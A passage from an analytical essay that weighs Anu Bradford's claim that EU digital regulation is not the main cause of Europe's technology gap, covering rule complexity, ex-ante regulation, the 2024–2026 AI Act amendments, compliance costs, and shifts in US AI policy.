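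She could reply that the remedy is more uniform European law, not weaker law. Garicano and colleagues partly agree. They want the EU to replace directives with regulations, and national rules to lapse wherever the EU has legislated for the single market. Like Bradford, they also call for simpler bankruptcy law and more flexible labor rules. They cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that barriers within the EU are equivalent to tariffs of 44% on goods and 110% on services. If that is even roughly right, it supports her view that the divided market is a major cause. They differ from her mainly in wanting the EU to regulate much less.

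### Many laws and many authorities

Bradford's argument that one EU law is simpler than 27 national ones assumes that companies face only one law in practice. Sánchez de la Cruz does not mention Bradford, but he disputes this assumption in his paper for EPICENTER, a network of twelve think tanks that promotes free markets. He argues that the EU promises to simplify its rules while adding new layers of them, and that a start-up spared paperwork in one area may face new duties in another.

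His model for reform is the Canadian province of British Columbia, which removed 37% of its 383,000 regulatory requirements within three years of a 2001 pledge. The province's economy then grew faster than the Canadian average. This is weak evidence about digital law, because the cuts covered rules of every kind and a before-and-after comparison does not isolate their effect.

In the summer of 2026, the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel measured the complexity by coding the 34 binding instruments of EU digital law. He reports in *The European Innovation Act, tested* (2026) that they contain 1,400 definitions, often with different meanings for the same concept, and involve 328 distinct bodies. Of their 440 provisions on coordination, only 98 connect one instrument to another. A company whose product falls under several laws may therefore deal with authorities that have no formal duty to consult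 each other.

Schrepel then applied the same method to the European Innovation Act, which the Commission proposed on September 9, 2026 to help public bodies buy research and companies borrow against their patents. Twenty-two of its 28 definitions have no counterpart in the existing laws. The proposal requires public buyers to comply with the GDPR but does not connect them to the authorities that enforce it.

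These counts measure legal texts, not what companies spend. Most companies will never deal with more than a few of the 328 bodies, and 27 separate sets of national laws might require even more bodies. But the counts weaken Bradford's assumption that legislating at the EU level makes the rules simpler. Whether it does depends on how well the EU's laws fit together, which her comparison of one law with 27 leaves out.

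### Rules made in advance

Some critics object to the EU regulating companies before they have done harm. Traditional antitrust law punishes a company after it has harmed competition, whereas the DMA tells the largest platforms in advance what they may not do. In *Ex Ante Digital Regulation*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, Howell (2026) argues that such laws may increase competition in the short term but reduce innovation in the long term. Her colleague Mark Jamison criticizes European regulation more broadly. In *Europe's Tech Strategy* (2025), he attributes American success to capital markets, entrepreneurial culture and flexible regulation. Bradford also credits the first two, so his account differs from hers mainly in crediting flexible regulation.

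Meyers and de Streel give the fullest answer to Howell's kind of objection in their September 2026 paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE). Amazon, Microsoft, Booking.com and four public regulators, all CERRE members, provided support or input, but CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the contents. Meyers and de Streel cite Bradford's article and agree with her that regulation has no single effect on innovation, and they also ask when the effect is likely to be good.

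Their first condition is a market failure that companies can't fix themselves. A dominant platform may block innovations that threaten its business, and rules made in advance can then let new companies in. The authors give the example of opening telephone networks to competitors. Companies may also fail to agree on a common standard. In the early 1990s European rules required mobile networks to use one standard, GSM, while the United States let several compete, and Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders in network equipment. The authors warn that a regulator who chooses a standard too early may lock in a poor one.

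Even when there is a market failure, companies need a realistic alternative to what a rule restricts. A rule that only makes existing business more expensive is unlikely to help. Meyers and de Streel therefore favor setting demanding goals, letting companies choose how to meet them, and giving them reliable guidance and enough time to adapt.

They are more skeptical than Bradford about digital law. They divide the Porter hypothesis into three versions: regulation can redirect innovation, it can prompt some innovation that would not otherwise happen, and it can make companies more productive overall. The evidence for the first two is reasonably good, but the third is more controversial, and very little research tests any of them on digital rules. Digital innovation is fast, hard to predict, and often comes from new companies, so detailed rules are more likely to hinder it. They note that the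 GDPR did not produce the thriving European privacy technology industry that lawmakers wanted.

They still reject general deregulation. They advise policymakers to be suspicious when large, established companies want a rule removed and smaller, younger ones want to keep it. They give this advice even though Amazon and Microsoft are among the paper's supporters.

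## The argument in the dispute over the AI Act, 2024 to 2026

Bradford claims least about AI, the newest subject in her article. She writes that it is "too early to draw any definitive conclusions" about how AI rules affect innovation. When the law review published the article in October 2024, the AI Act had been in force for two months and none of its duties applied yet, so she could only compare predictions.

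Critics expected the Act to slow AI down because compliance costs money and because regulators, who may understand the technology less well than the companies they supervise, may write rules that are hard to follow. A developer might also have to retrain a model for Europe without data that EU law excludes, which could leave Europeans with a worse product. Bradford replies that some developers may instead build all their models to the EU's standard.

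On the other side, she describes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. She also reports the Commission's two main arguments for the Act. The first was that an EU law would provide legal certainty, since the member states would otherwise write their own laws, and a German expert commission had already proposed a scheme with five levels of risk. The second was that the Act would build trust, since people would avoid AI if it repeatedly harmed them, and companies meeting high standards would win customers.

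The argument about trust is hard to test. *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?* (Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-country survey in which respondents did not want AI to develop unchecked. But people can want rules without using AI more once the rules exist. The Act also binds every company that serves users in the EU, so obeying it does not distinguish a European company from an American one in the European market. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, according to figures cited by Nagrath (2026) in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*.

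Bradford adds that parts of the industry wanted regulation. Her examples include OpenAI's chief technology officer, who called for it in 2023, and the entrepreneurs and engineers who asked for a pause in training the largest models. But they were worried about the dangers of AI, which is different from believing that rules would produce more innovation.

### From the Draghi report to Congress

Mario Draghi published his report on European competitiveness in September 2024, a few weeks before Bradford's article appeared. Like her, he blames markets and capital for much of the technology gap. Nearly 30% of the unicorns founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Funds in the EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for American funds.

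Unlike Bradford, Draghi also blames digital regulation. He counts about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He also criticizes the AI Act's extra duties for general-purpose models (those that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that some leading models had already passed. Nagrath cites a count of 12 developers that have probably passed it since, of which seven are American and one is European. The rule therefore directly affects very few European companies, though it could discourage others from training a model that large.

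Draghi's report is good support for Bradford's list of causes, but he thinks digital law belongs on it too. He does not estimate how much of the gap comes from regulation.

The dispute became diplomatic on February 11, 2025, when the American vice president, J. D. Vance, spoke at an AI summit in Paris. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and complained about the GDPR and the DSA. He also said that governments should be suspicious when a large, established company asks for safety rules, because the rules may protect it from competitors. This is a fair objection to Bradford's use of industry support. The same week, the Commission dropped a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. It said it foresaw no agreement, and the timing does not prove that American pressure was the reason.

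Three months later, the article became part of an American dispute over state AI laws. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws into a budget bill, and on May 21, 2025, a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation and American leadership. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025) list Bradford's article among 22 items from the Democratic minority, alongside statements against the ban from consumer groups and state officials. Its inclusion shows that someone thought it useful to that side, but is not evidence that it changed any votes.

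The Republican majority's documents included a letter from start-up founders who supported the ban. The founders counted more than 600 state AI bills that year and warned that an "inconsistent 50-state patchwork" would break companies like theirs. Bradford makes a similar argument for EU-wide laws. Her argument supports a single national law better than it supports having none, and the ban would have removed the state laws without replacing them with a federal law, although the founders hoped Congress would write one soon afterward. The House passed the bill by one vote the day after the hearing, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban.

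### How the EU amended the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because they are used in areas such as hiring, education or law enforcement. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Companies that supply these systems must manage their risks, document how they work and allow for human oversight. European standards bodies were supposed to write technical standards explaining how to meet these duties, but they fell behind schedule.

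On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The duties for high-risk AI systems would start once standards and other support were available, and would be delayed by at most 16 months, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). The European Parliament wanted fixed dates so that companies could plan. It adopted that position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

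The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, sets fixed dates. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for makers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
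| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
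| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

As of December 2026, companies that make general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for obeying EU copyright law. The Commission can fine them if they do not. No company yet has to meet the main duties for high-risk AI systems.

Besides changing the dates, lawmakers allowed all small and medium-sized companies to use a simplified system for quality management, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may run its own regulatory sandbox and must give smaller companies priority access. The Office also becomes the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so fewer national authorities are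 involved. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the package as a first step, to be followed by a review of the combined effect of all EU digital laws.

The case for delay was mostly practical. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, argued in its statement *AI omnibus* (2026) that companies could not realistically comply while standards and guidance were missing and several member states were still setting up their authorities. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still drafts in July 2026. EU lawmakers accepted this reasoning and wrote that the missing standards and authorities had made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

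Some companies wanted the amendment to go much further. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked the EU to raise the computing threshold that Draghi had criticized, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Lawmakers did not raise the threshold.

Opponents saw the delay as a favor to large companies. Agustín Reyna, who heads the European consumer organization BEUC, told Euronews that the proposal was deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". The Good Lobby, a nonprofit, objects that a delay does not simplify complicated rules and that the amendment may have complicated them further. Job applicants whom a hiring system rejects unfairly must also wait 16 months longer for the Act's safeguards. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 lost some of the benefit of starting early.

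The case for delay seems stronger on the narrow question of dates, because a company cannot follow standards that do not exist. But the same argument also weakens the Commission's claim that the Act would create legal certainty. The Act's strictness was only part of the problem, because for almost two years companies had a law without knowing exactly how to obey it, and for the last eight months of that time they did not know when its main duties would begin.

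Bradford (2025) made her clearest recent statement on the EU's AI rules before the proposal, in an August 2025 opinion article. She wrote that America's retreat from AI regulation gave Europe a chance to lead, one it should "embrace, not abandon out of appeasement or misplaced fear". She noted that South Korea had passed a similar law and that Brazil, Canada and India were working on theirs. On the podcast Europe Inside Out, she described regulatory sovereignty as one aspect of sovereignty. We cannot tell from either statement whether she supports the delay. She could accept it as better implementation or reject it as a retreat.

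### What the Act costs, and why its results are not yet known

The most widely used cost estimates are from 2021. In a letter to the House subcommittee, Engine, an American start-up advocacy group, cited an EU-funded study to say that the Act would cost a company well over $200,000 at first and nearly $80,000 a year after that. It also cited the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, which estimated the initial cost at nearly $500,000. Engine compared these sums with a very young start-up's budget of roughly $50,000 a month. At that rate, the initial cost would use up between four and ten months of the start-up's money.

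Few start-ups would face such a bill. The estimates are for a company that supplies a high-risk system and has to build a quality-management system from scratch, and the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The cost could still be a serious obstacle for a small company that builds high-risk AI. Both estimates are also based on the Commission's first draft, which had no separate duties for general-purpose models, so they leave out later simplifications and some later costs.

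In ITIF's September 2026 analysis, Nagrath bases her argument on fines instead. She points out that a fine can reach 7% of a company's worldwide revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. Her example is Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 fiscal year and expected about $13 billion a year from AI. A 7% fine would be $19.7 billion, more than the company expected to earn from AI in a year.

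That calculation gives the largest fine Microsoft could face under the Act, not its likely cost. The 7% limit applies only to banned practices, such as social scoring. The limit is 3%, or about $8.5 billion, for breaking the rules on high-risk systems or general-purpose models, and a company that obeys the law pays no fine. Nagrath's main complaint is that the burden falls mostly on American companies, because they supply most of the models and many of the high-risk systems. If she is right, the Act is a poor explanation for Europe's lag, since it costs American companies more than European ones.

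The Act has already affected some products. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, began to watermark Claude's text to comply with the Act's marking rule. Watermarking slightly changes a model's odds of picking particular words, which leaves a pattern that software can detect. Mike Masnick, who edits Techdirt, wrote in August that many users were upset. He thinks the rule burdens honest users and addresses a threat that never really appeared, but he also thinks Anthropic seems to have gone further than the law requires.

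The best-known delays to AI products in Europe involved laws other than the AI Act. Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, two months later than in many other countries, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. Apple blamed the DMA when it held back Apple Intelligence features, which reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones. Meta postponed its AI assistant in 2024 because of a dispute over training AI on Europeans' posts. These cases support the worry that Europeans will get new products late, which can slow companies that want to use them. They do not show that Europeans invented less, and the late arrival of an American product may even give a European competitor some time.

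Nobody can yet measure the Act's effect on innovation, because its main high-risk duties have not started. Companies and investors may react to a law in advance, but they reacted more strongly to the GDPR once it applied than when the EU enacted it. Moving the Act's dates makes a before-and-after comparison even harder, as does the AI boom, which has changed investment everywhere. European AI companies raised record venture capital in 2025, but they might have raised even more without the Act, so the record is not evidence that the Act helped or that it did no harm.

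Europe was already well behind the United States in AI before the AI Act took effect in 2024, so the Act did not cause that initial gap. The effects it did have are harder to determine. In 2022, American companies invested six times as much in AI as European ones, according to a McKinsey report that Bradford cites. Draghi found that 70% of the foundation models developed since 2017 came from the United States. However, the GDPR already limited the use of personal data for training before the Act.

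### Europe's progress on the other causes

Bradford advised the EU to work on its markets, capital, bankruptcy law and immigration. The EU has started on all four, mostly since the Draghi report. In March 2026 the Commission proposed "EU Inc.", an optional kind of company with the same basic rules in every member state, which founders could register online within 48 hours. This would make it easier to start a company and take foreign investment, but a company hiring in a second country would still face different tax and labor laws there.

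On capital, the Commission proposed changing pension rules in November 2025 so that pension funds could invest more in shares, including those of private companies. The proposal resembles the American pension reform that Bradford describes. The EU also planned a fund of about €5 billion for technology companies that need large investments. That is much smaller than the $121 billion annual gap in venture investment, so changes to pension law could matter much more.

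Progress on bankruptcy has been narrower. In November 2025 the Parliament and the member states agreed on a directive that brings parts of national insolvency law closer together. It mainly helps creditors recover assets and allows the sale of a failing business while it is still operating. The 2019 directive had already dealt with the issue that matters most to a founder who fails, by generally limiting the time before an entrepreneur's debts are discharged to three years.

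The EU has less power over immigration, because member states decide how many workers to admit. In 2025 it agreed to create an online platform that matches employers with skilled workers abroad. Member states can choose whether to join. The EU also set aside €500 million to attract researchers. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it wanted to raise €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centers for training AI. Bradford says little in her article about computing power, which has become one of the largest costs of developing AI.

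The proposed European Innovation Act is meant to help companies, but it would also add restrictions. Schrepel counts 366 rules in the proposal and reports that it would be the first EU digital law to exclude a company because of who owns it. He compares this to Frédéric Bastiat's 1845 satire, in which candlemakers ask the French government to protect them from competition from the sun. A preference for European suppliers might give young companies their first customers, but public buyers could pay more or get worse products.

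### Changes on the American side

Bradford's comparison relies on American policy in early 2024, when the United States welcomed foreign talent and left AI companies largely alone. Both policies have since changed. In September 2025 President Donald Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Google could afford that for a top researcher much more easily than a start-up could. The Institute of International Education reported that 17% fewer new foreign students enrolled at American universities that autumn. Many of America's leading AI researchers first came as students, so the decline may take years to affect American companies.

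Federal AI policy also became less predictable. In 2025 the administration opposed most AI regulation, and that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 he signed an order for a voluntary system that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

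*AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the administration's approach "haphazard at best" and possibly unconstitutional. A company can plan for a strict law it has read, but not for an order that arrives after it has released a product. Europe gives companies more warning, though it too changed the AI Act a few days before a deadline.

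Despite these events, the United States still has the advantages that Bradford considered most important, including one large market, deep capital markets and a forgiving bankruptcy law, and its companies still lead in AI. But it is no longer accurate to contrast a Europe that regulates AI with an America that does not. Toma (2026) writes in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* that Austria now hopes to attract leading AI companies to the EU. Toma thinks Europe's stable laws have become an attraction, but asks whether they can make up for its lack of American computing power.
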